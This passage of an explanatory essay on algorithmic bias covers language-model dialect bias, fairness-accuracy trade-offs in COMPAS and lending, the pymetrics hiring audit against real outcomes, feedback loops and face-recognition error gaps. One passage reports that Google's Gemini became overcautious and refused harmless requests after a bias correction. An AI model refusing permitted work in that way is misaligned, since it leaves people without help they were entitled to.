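
After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that this reduces openly stated bias but leaves the bias that shapes a model's decisions. They cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models described African Americans favorably when asked about them directly, but when given only the dialect, they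 assigned its speakers to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

The 2026 article is a commentary that reviews existing studies, some by Lehr and Banaji themselves, and presents no new experiment. Lehr owns shares in a company that works on debiasing. The newest model in the dialect study was GPT-4, which is several generations old, but Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with indirect tests in 2025.

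Instructions are the easiest remedy, because an employer can write them without the developer's help, but they are unreliable. In hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, realistic details brought bias back despite instructions not to discriminate. The researchers had more success changing the models' internal processing. They compared the lists of numbers with which a model represented texts associated with black and white people, and with men and women, to find one direction in the numbers that corresponded to race and another that corresponded to sex. As the model read a CV, they shifted its numbers along these directions to a neutral point. Differences in interview rates, which had reached 12%, fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The models' general performance barely declined.

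This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to remove bias from language models before deployment, but the method applies only to traits for which someone has found a direction. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the supermarket could not use it on a chatbot it rents over the internet, though the chatbot's provider could.

### What removal costs

The standard view has long been that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Kamiran and Calders proved a version of this. If two groups are the same size and a model predicts perfectly, each percentage point cut from the gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by half a point. For a perfect version of the supermarket's tool, closing the 30-point gap would lower accuracy by 15 points, or 30 wrong decisions among 200 applicants. Imperfect tools that produce scores lose less accuracy at first, because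 engineers can begin with borderline applicants, about whom the tool was nearly guessing. Accuracy falls faster as they move on to clearer cases.

But how much accuracy a tool loses when bias is removed depends on how bias is measured. A perfectly accurate tool already has equal error rates, so it would lose no accuracy by meeting Hardt and colleagues' standard. The loss also depends on whether the labels are correct. Kamiran and Calders conceded in 2011 that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

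In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the claim, from research on the COMPAS risk scores, that common fairness rules "sacrifice some degree of public safety". They object that this research counts arrests, not crimes. By one estimate they cite, black Americans make up 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. A model can therefore get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

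Cofone and Khern-am-nuai worked with 60,789 COMPAS records that ProPublica had published. Since the program is secret, they trained a common statistical model, a logistic regression, on the records. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions, so training had added to the bias. The researchers think this could matter in court, because correcting a distortion that the model introduced is easier to defend than favouring a group.

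They then trained a series of models under growing pressure to give black people and others low-risk ratings at the same rate. For black people, accuracy fell from 76.0% in the most accurate model to 52.5% in the most equal one, and for everyone else it fell from 81.9% to 78.2%. The original data did not show who reoffended, so the researchers also compared the two models using follow-up arrest records.

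| Rated high risk | Most accurate model | Most equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 63 of 359 | 2 of 359 |
| Black, new arrest | 155 of 262 | 12 of 262 |
| Others, no new arrest | 27 of 444 | 1 of 444 |
| Others, new arrest | 55 of 179 | 8 of 179 |

These counts do not support the article's conclusion very well. The equal model reaches parity much as Model 3 did, by giving almost everyone the same answer, and rates about 98% of people low risk. Biased policing could mean that some of the black people with new arrests were never dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the model should also identify far fewer people of other races (8 instead of 55). The researchers point out that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so the claim that the model is still accurate about crime is an inference they could not test.

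Their second experiment, which pushed the models toward equal error rates instead of equal ratings, is better evidence. Among people with no new arrest, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% for black people and from 10% to 3% for others. In the follow-up records, the share of all ratings that were right fell only slightly, from 74.6% to 74.2% for black people and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. But in the article's separate accuracy comparison, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 69.2% for black people and rose slightly for everyone else.

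In the follow-up records, the adjusted model flagged only 180 of the 441 people with new arrests, down from 290. It made about as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them were false alarms and more were misses. Overall accuracy counts the two kinds of mistake equally, but whether the change made the model worse depends on how one weighs needless detention against crimes that detention would have prevented.

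Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications from 2019. In that study, a fairness adjustment raised the number of black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and increased approvals of other applicants by 6%. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 for black applicants, but it was measured as agreement with lenders' past decisions, which were themselves suspected of bias. The study doesn't show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

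### Equally accurate, less discriminatory

Sometimes a supplier can reduce bias without losing accuracy, because many models can be equally accurate. The supermarket's tool makes the right decision about 171 of 200 applicants. Suppose another version recommends 46 qualified and 3 unqualified people from group A, and 26 qualified and 8 unqualified people from group B. It is also right about 171 applicants, but its impact ratio is 0.69 instead of 0.60. A supplier that trained only the first model would not find this less biased one.

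In a 2024 law review article quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Emily Black and colleagues argued that such alternatives almost always exist and that developers and deployers should have a duty to look for them. Some already do, including the hiring company pymetrics, which compared versions of its models for adverse impact before releasing one.

This is a strong argument for testing before release, since training 50 more models is often inexpensive. But the best of them may not be good enough, and the alternative above still fails the four-fifths rule. If the supplier compares 500 models on the same 200 applicants, one will probably look fair by luck, so the supplier needs to check the chosen model on fresh data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) showed that finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of accuracy is, in general, computationally intractable. A supplier can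 therefore report that it searched and found an improvement, but it usually can't establish that nothing better exists.

### Levelling down

To equalize error rates, the bank had to lower its approval rate for creditworthy people in group A from 80% to 67%. It could do so by ignoring the scores of about a fifth of group A's applicants and approving a random tenth of those applicants. This helps nobody in group B. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a system under their stricter standard performs only as well as the worst-served group allows.

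They regard this as an advantage, because without the rule the people whom the model predicts badly suffer from its errors. Under the rule, the bank loses good customers until it finds better information about group B, so it has a reason to look for that information.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell objected in 2023 that many fairness methods reach parity by making some people worse off and no one better off. Suppose a skin-cancer app finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin. Its maker could equalise the rates by discarding some correct warnings to light-skinned users, but more people would die and no dark-skinned patient would benefit. The three critics would instead have the maker raise the detection rate for the worse-served group, for example by requiring a minimum level of performance for every group.

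The objection is weaker when the thing being shared out is scarce. If the supermarket has 80 interview slots, a slot that one applicant loses goes to someone else. Hardt and colleagues' incentive works only if the maker can improve the system in a reasonable time. A regulator who wants parity without needless harm could hold back the app until it reaches the minimum for everyone, though patients would go without it in the meantime.

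### When the repair fails

A correction can also leave a bias in place that the original test no longer detects. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published a way to remove gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words. They found the direction in the numbers that separates "he" from "she" and removed it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", after which their measure no longer showed the bias.

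Three years later Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female before such a correction. They trained a simple program on 1,000 of them to predict from the corrected numbers which way the others had leaned. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 98% using the uncorrected numbers. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words that had leaned the same way. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a method that provably stops any linear program, the simplest kind, from recovering the trait, though more complex programs may still succeed.

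Information that a program can recover does no harm unless it affects a decision. That is a reason to judge a repair by the decisions that follow, as Karvonen and Marks did with interview rates, rather than by the measure that guided the repair.

According to a Reuters report of October 2018, a team at Amazon began building programs in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the programs neutral toward those terms but could not be sure that they would not discriminate against women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters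 never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Several sides of the dispute can cite this case. Testing revealed the bias before Amazon came to rely on the tool, and the company abandoned a system it could not trust. But the repair dealt only with individual words, though the bias came from a decade of hiring. No method can rule out every proxy in advance, but Amazon could still have measured how much bias remained by comparing the tool's ratings of equally qualified men and women on new CVs.

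Google's attempt to correct bias in Gemini, its AI system, led to new errors in February 2024. Image generators had often drawn doctors and executives as white men, so Google had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 then received pictures of black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It explained that the adjustment had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. The correction would have passed a test that included only requests for "a doctor" or "a chief executive".

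## Why a system that passed its tests can discriminate in use

The best-documented case is a hiring tool from pymetrics that screened job applicants with online games. The company tested its models against the four-fifths rule and said it released only those that passed. In 2020 university researchers inspected the process and confirmed that it worked as the company described. In May 2026 another team published an analysis of the models' recommendations about real applicants and reported adverse impact against black applicants in about a tenth of the positions it could check.

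### How pymetrics tested its models

Applicants played a core set of twelve short games that were derived from psychological studies and had no winners or losers. The games measured things like how readily players took risks and how fast they processed information. The version the researchers saw in 2020 produced 64 numbers per player.

To build a model for the supermarket's shift managers, pymetrics would have had 50 to 100 of the chain's best managers play the games. It would have added a sample of past players from its database to represent ordinary applicants, then used a training program to look for a formula that separated the good managers from the rest. The company used a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, only for testing. These players had volunteered their race and sex, and the company chose equal numbers from each group.

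Employers typically saw applicants sorted into three tiers, with boundaries at the 50th and 70th score percentiles. The company compared the groups' pass rates at both boundaries. If a model's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the program tried other combinations of game results. If it found no model that was both accurate enough and fair enough, the company asked the client to reconsider which employees counted as good. The company released a model only if it passed.

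This claim was specific enough for outsiders to check.

### What the auditors checked

Four computer scientists from Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020 (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). They checked whether the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and whether the models used race or sex as inputs. They also checked whether a dishonest client or a careless employee could get a biased model past the test, and whether pymetrics's data cleaning distorted the results.

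The calculation was correct, and the training data contained neither race nor sex. The auditors then made up groups of "good employees" to trick the program, but the code always ran the test. Human error was a bigger risk, because nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

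The auditors examined missing data most closely. Some players skip games, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median result of all players. Since some groups had more gaps than others, this could have hidden a bias. They tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model they were examining still met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

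The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or check combined groups such as black women. They did not examine whether the games predict good work. They saw the code for seven finished models, but the data for only one. They also did not examine the retests that the company said it ran every year on actual applicants, after which it replaced any model that failed.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university. According to Wilson, Mislove and colleagues in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors published the contract and budget, and argued that few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as independent. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly, and at the company's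 request they removed the section on model training from their full report. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The audit's agreed scope mattered more than the payment, which does not appear to have changed the findings. The scope confined the audit to how the models performed on the company's own test group. This group consisted of people who had applied for other jobs through pymetrics and had chosen to report their race and sex. The auditors recognized that they could not tell whether these people resembled the applicants for any particular job, but the yearly retests reassured them, even though they had not examined those retests.

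Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, nevertheless presented the audit as an example of accountable AI "done well".

### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation. For the average position, 58% of applicants were recommended. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, reasoning that nobody was likely to look at them when the average position received 2,404 applications.

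The recommendations pass the four-fifths rule when all positions are combined. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio is 0.90. The company's own researchers had published a similar result in 2023. The results differ when each position is tested separately, as intended under the US guidelines.

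| Applicants | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The last column gives the share of each group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact against that group. For black applicants, this is much higher than the share of positions with adverse impact, because those positions attracted more black applicants than other positions did. If the models had recommended black applicants for those 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, who were far more numerous, the figure is 29,320.

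These counts include a correction for repeated testing. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact against black applicants rises from 82 to 136. With the correction, the problem affected 8 of 48 positions in computing and mathematics but only 2 of 64 in sales. Black women, whom the audit had not considered as a group, fared especially badly. About 44% of their applications went to positions where the models recommended them significantly less often than the combination of race and sex with the highest selection rate.

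Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive she was surprised because pymetrics' published audits of pooled data had shown no measurable bias. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2026).

### What the study can and cannot explain

On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues attribute the earlier clean results to pooling. Pooling explains why the company's overall figures looked good, but not the whole case, because the company said it tested every model before release and the Northeastern auditors had confirmed that the test worked. Something must have changed between testing and use on real applicants, at least for the models that went through the standard process.

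One likely reason is that the same model often served several positions. The study's data contains 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a model could pass on the company's test group, do well at one employer and fail at another. A model that passed with a ratio of 0.81 also had almost no margin for differences between the test group and the real applicants. Some clients had the test itself changed to suit them. The company's written procedure for comparing groups also excluded any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a position, so a retest could have left out black applicants where they were few.

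All of this is conjecture, because the researchers did not have each model's original test results and could not compare its ratio before release with its ratio in use. They also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model had been available.

Race is missing for 60% of the applicants, and more than half of the positions had too few applicants recorded as black to analyse. The researchers therefore think their totals are too low. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the share with adverse impact could be higher or lower among the positions they could not check. They had data from only one supplier, and tools that read CVs may behave differently from tools that score games.

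The study also doesn't show that any employer broke the law, since adverse impact alone is not proof. It didn't measure how well the applicants would have worked, or compare the models with human recruiters choosing among the same people. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, claims that the tools "increase racial bias", but the paper shows a disparity without evidence of an increase, because it is unknown what the employers would have done without the tool.

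### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same hiring model, it can also harm people in a way that no test of that model alone would detect. If a recruiter at one company misjudges an applicant, a recruiter at another may still judge her fairly, but if both companies use the same model, the second will repeat the mistake. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and "systemic rejection" when an applicant is turned down for every position she applies for.

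Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers calculated how many to expect if the decisions were independent. For positions with selection rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the expected share is

P(no recommendation) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ).

For example, if three positions have recommendation rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of people who apply to all three should be recommended for none.

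Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have got none. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.02% by the same rough calculation. That group is small, but the observed rate exceeded the researchers' more exact baseline at every number of applications.

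Part of the cause is that the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her for most of a year. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer.

How much of the excess comes from sharing a supplier is less clear. The researchers compared their data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and even recruiters with no connection to each other will tend to reject the same weak candidates. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the two studies.

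A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected people were not simply unfit for work. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 of its models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each applicant to models that similar people had encountered, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

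Systemic rejection need not follow race or sex, so discrimination law may not protect the people it affects. It can still make existing disadvantages worse. Long unemployment makes employers less likely to interview someone, so a person whom one supplier's models keep rejecting may later do worse with employers who have never used those models.

### Applicants who differ from the test group

The supermarket's supplier can run into this problem even if its calculations are correct. Suppose it tests a model on equal numbers of school-leavers and people with ten years' experience in each group. The chain then uses the model for a senior job for which 90% of applicants are experienced.

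| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-leavers | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Experienced people | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Test group (half and half) | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Real applicants (90% experienced) | 52% | 34% | 0.65 |

The model was already biased against experienced people from group B when it was tested, but the school-leavers in the test group lowered the measured bias enough for it to pass. Researchers call such a change in the people a model judges "population shift". The supplier could have caught this problem by reporting the results for experienced people separately, but there are many ways to divide applicants, and the supplier may not know which will matter.

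Recruitment can produce a similar gap even if the model treats applicants with the same experience identically. Suppose it recommends 70% of experienced applicants and 40% of school-leavers, whatever their group. If the chain's advertisements attract group A applicants who are 80% experienced and group B applicants who are 80% school-leavers, the model will recommend 64% of group A and 46% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.72, but retraining the model may be the wrong remedy. The figures that Bommasani and colleagues report could include cases of both kinds.

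Applicants also change over time. Stanford HAI notes that by 2026 companies were receiving nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, partly because AI tools made applying easier. A model tested on 2022 applicants may be screening a very different group.

Testing the model again on the real applicants, as pymetrics said it did every year, works only if there are enough of them. Suppose a position receives 2,404 applications from the same mix of people as the whole study. About 342 applicants would report that they were white and 86 that they were black. Suppose also that the model recommends 58.3% of the white applicants and 43.7% of the black applicants, which is three-quarters of the white rate. After all the applications are in, *z* is about 2.4, above the threshold of 1.96. Halfway through, when the model has already judged about 1,200 people, *z* is only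 1.7, so a careful analyst would have to report that the gap might be due to chance.

### People who use the scores unevenly

Most of these tools advise a person, who may follow the advice more often for one group than for another. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 applicants from each group, so its impact ratio is 1. A recruiter interviews all 50 recommended applicants from group A, plus 5 rejected ones whose CVs she likes. She interviews none of the rejected applicants from group B, and drops 15 of the recommended ones because something about them worries her. She therefore interviews 55 people from group A and 35 from group B, so the impact ratio of the whole process is 0.64.

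Bommasani and colleagues did not know how recruiters used the recommendations in their study, and the research they cite has mixed findings. Some studies found that employers who followed an algorithm hired better or less conventional applicants. But Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), who studied hiring at a large company, found that people made more discriminatory decisions with algorithmic recommendations than with their own judgment alone.

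*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about bias helps. The researchers asked 48 Americans with no special expertise, half of them black and half white, to grant or deny parole to offenders. They took the cases from the COMPAS records but copied each criminal history onto black and white men and women, so that neither race nor sex was related to reoffending.

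Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the system's racial bias. There was no real system; the researchers balanced the recommendations to be right half the time for every group and generated the charts from random numbers. For each participant, they then compared how often black and white offenders who had not reoffended were wrongly denied parole.

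| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average racial gap in false positives (points) | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| Gap that coin flips would produce (points) | 38 | 27 | 20 |
| Decisions that followed the advice | – | 59% | 57% |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made people fairer than they were alone, but the fourth row of the table, which is not in their paper, gives a reason to doubt this. They measured the size of the gap regardless of which group it favoured, and in the first condition each participant saw only two black and two white offenders who had not reoffended. With so few cases, someone who flipped a coin would show an average gap of 38 points. With four times as many cases, the gap would shrink to 20 without anyone becoming fairer. The researchers report that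 a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the observed gaps are close enough to those from coin flips that the improvement may be mostly an artefact of the number of cases.

The last row shows that participants went against the advice in about two-fifths of cases. Auditors who checked only the advice would have found it perfectly balanced between the races, but would have learned little about who got parole. An employer or a court would most need to know whether participants followed the advice more readily for one race than for the other, which the paper does not report.

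### Feedback loops

In the cases so far, the data from use is at least an accurate record of what happened, but sometimes the system's own decisions determine what gets recorded. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because more officers used to work in the first. A program sends patrols to the district with the most recorded crime. Officers record 10 new incidents per round, and only where they patrol.

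The program sends every patrol to the first district. After one round, the records show 70 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, so the case for patrolling the first looks stronger. After ten rounds, the first district has 80% of the recorded crime but still half of the real crime.

| Incidents recorded in districts 1 and 2 | All patrols to district 1 | Patrols in proportion to records | Patrols split equally |
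|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| After 5 rounds | 110 and 40 (73%) | 90 and 60 (60%) | 85 and 65 (57%) |
| After 10 rounds | 160 and 40 (80%) | 120 and 80 (60%) | 110 and 90 (55%) |

The percentages show the first district's share. If the police divide their patrols in proportion to past records, the original error stays the same. Only the equal split, which ignores the program's forecast, makes the records more accurate.

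The usual check on a forecast would not reveal the problem. Someone who checked where the new incidents had occurred would find them all in the district the program had picked, and might conclude that the program was always right.

Real police departments also learn of crimes from victims, regardless of where officers patrol, and this weakens the loop. The loop is weakest for burglary, which people usually report, and strongest for offences such as drug possession, which officers mostly discover themselves. Baumann cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur, disproportionately sent police to black and Latino neighbourhoods. A loop could produce that pattern, but so could biased records from before the program was introduced.

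Operators can break such a loop by correcting the incoming records for where the police had been looking. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) showed that a program can then recover the true crime rates. To make that correction, the operators have to suspect a problem and keep a record of patrols as well as crimes.

Hiring can also create a feedback loop. A company like pymetrics bases its model of a good employee on people who already work for the client. If the client hired many of them because an earlier model recommended them, the next model's training data will partly reflect those recommendations.

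### What nobody learns about the people a system rejects

Even without a loop, an employer's records leave out how the people it rejected would have done. In the supermarket example, the tool recommended 31 of 100 applicants from group B, and 24 of them were qualified. Suppose the chain hires everyone the tool recommends. Its records would then fit either of these situations equally well:

| Group B | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
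|---|---|---|
| Recommended and qualified | 24 | 24 |
| Recommended but unqualified | 7 | 7 |
| Rejected although qualified | 6 | 30 |
| Rejected and unqualified | 63 | 39 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 44% |

The tool finds 80% of the qualified applicants in group A. In the first situation it finds the same share in group B, but in the second it misses more than half of them. The chain could use the tool for ten years without learning which situation it was in. It can calculate selection rates and predictive parity from its own records, but not true or false positive rates, because those depend on how many of the 69 people it turned away were qualified. Retraining the tool on data about the chain's employees would not help much, since the new model would learn about group B only from people the old one had selected.

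The chain could find out by hiring a few of the rejected applicants, chosen at random. If it hired 10 of the 69, it should expect about one good manager in the first situation and about four in the second. Ten is a small sample, and the chain would have to employ several people it expected to fail. A supermarket might accept this, but a court could hardly release prisoners at random to see who reoffends.

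Some missing outcomes are discovered later. If a skin-cancer app tells someone that a mole is harmless, another clinic may diagnose it as cancer two years later. But the app's maker will learn of the mistake only if somebody connects the two records, and patients who rarely see a doctor are the least likely to have a second record. The maker could therefore underestimate the app's errors most for people with the worst access to care.

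This makes it harder to rely on experience to correct a biased system. Moschella's argument for gradual improvement relies on data accumulating, but even after ten years, the chain's records would cover only the people it hired. Data from use can correct a bias only if someone collects what ordinary operation leaves out, such as applicants' race or the later careers of people the company rejected.

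People who want bias removed before deployment face a different difficulty, because a pass on one group of people is weak evidence about another. The pymetrics tests may well have prevented worse results, though nobody has published what the impact ratios would have been without them. Even so, a duty to test before release needs to come with a duty to test again on the real applicants, position by position. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool data from many employers instead.

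Detecting discrimination also requires access to the data. The supplier holds everyone's records, while an employer sees only its own applicants and a rejected applicant sees only her own result. Bommasani and colleagues could do their study because pymetrics volunteered its records, under a contract that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block publication. They worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

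## Whether bias shrinks as the technology improves

David Moschella argues for gradual correction partly because he expects bias to shrink as firms gain experience. Researchers have tested face recognition and language models for long enough to check that forecast against the results.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. *Gender Shades* (2018) reports that 80% of the faces in one well-known photo collection and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

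The companies received the results in December 2017, and their names became public the following February. In August 2018 a follow-up study ran the same portraits through new versions of the companies' programs. It also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. The gap in the table is the highest error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points, among four groups: lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

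| Program | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |

IBM took 66 days to release a new version, and the other two took about 190. Overall error fell along with the gap, so these companies did not have to give up accuracy to treat the groups more equally.

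The size of the measured improvement depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the follow-up study found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence.

### Missed matches and false matches

Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising a face. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people were citing studies of the first task as evidence about the second. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. To test face recognition itself, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

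In face recognition, a false negative is a missed match and a false positive is a match between two different people. A false negative on a locked phone means the owner has to try again, while a false positive in a police search can make a suspect of someone who was never at the scene.

Grother and colleagues found that false negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of 3. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and old people than among middle-aged people. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and a few very accurate search programs had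 no detectable differences in false positives.

False negatives, or missed matches, depended more on how the photos were taken. In mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, black and white people had the fewest false negatives. In photos taken more hastily at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false negatives.

Face recognition has improved greatly since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate in NIST's tests for comparing two good portraits fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, and the best algorithm now misses about one true match in 800. The error rate for searches of a large mugshot collection fell by a factor of five.

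All of this improvement is in missed matches. For the portrait test, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match, then counts the true matches the algorithm misses. Old and new algorithms therefore have the same overall rate of false matches in this test. A buyer of a better algorithm can keep the threshold loose to get more leads, so the improvement helps innocent people only if the buyer instead sets a stricter threshold to get fewer false matches.

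The remaining false matches are spread very unevenly across groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares people with others of the same sex, age group and region of birth, because a program is most likely to confuse them. The top algorithm of March 2025 produced a false match in about one in 15,000 comparisons among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and in about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

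These ratios are less certain than they look. The narrowest groups have few photographs, so a ratio between two of them is noisy. A visa photograph filed under the wrong name also counts as a false match, and these filing errors may be more common in some countries than others. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company finds racial differences of about 1.5 times. He has a commercial interest in a low number, but he may have seen data closer to ordinary use than NIST's.

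These figures make it hard to tell whether the gaps have narrowed since 2019, because Grother and colleagues described the range across 189 algorithms, while the later averages cover only the ten best. The Federation of American Scientists therefore compared successive versions of individual companies' algorithms, which NIST had tested under the same conditions since 2018. Some companies substantially cut both the absolute gap and the ratio between groups within two or three years. Others became more accurate overall without reducing the ratio, and in some cases the ratio grew. General progress evidently doesn't guarantee a fairer product, though some companies have made theirs fairer.

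Whether a constant ratio between groups' error rates matters depends on how low the rates are and how often people use the system. If a new version of a police search program halves the rate of false matches for everyone, but the police run three times as many searches, the total number of false matches rises by 50%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 10,000 searches, group A | 2 | 1 |
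| False matches per 10,000 searches, group B | 10 | 5 |
| Absolute gap per 10,000 searches | 8 | 4 |
| Ratio between groups | 5 | 5 |
| Searches per group each year | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| People falsely matched each year, A and B | 2 and 10 | 3 and 15 |

A supplier could truthfully report that the gap had halved, while a critic could also truthfully report that group B was still five times as likely to be misidentified and that more of its members were under suspicion than before. If the misidentification rates were one and two in a billion, as in an example the Federation gives, the ratio would hardly matter.

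### The British police database

Police in the United Kingdom can compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software they use, made by the German company Cognitec, received a major upgrade in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, in government tests the next year, it returned seven times as many correct matches as before. Like earlier versions, it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups.

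The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a fuller test in the winter of 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results says that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the database. It also says that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

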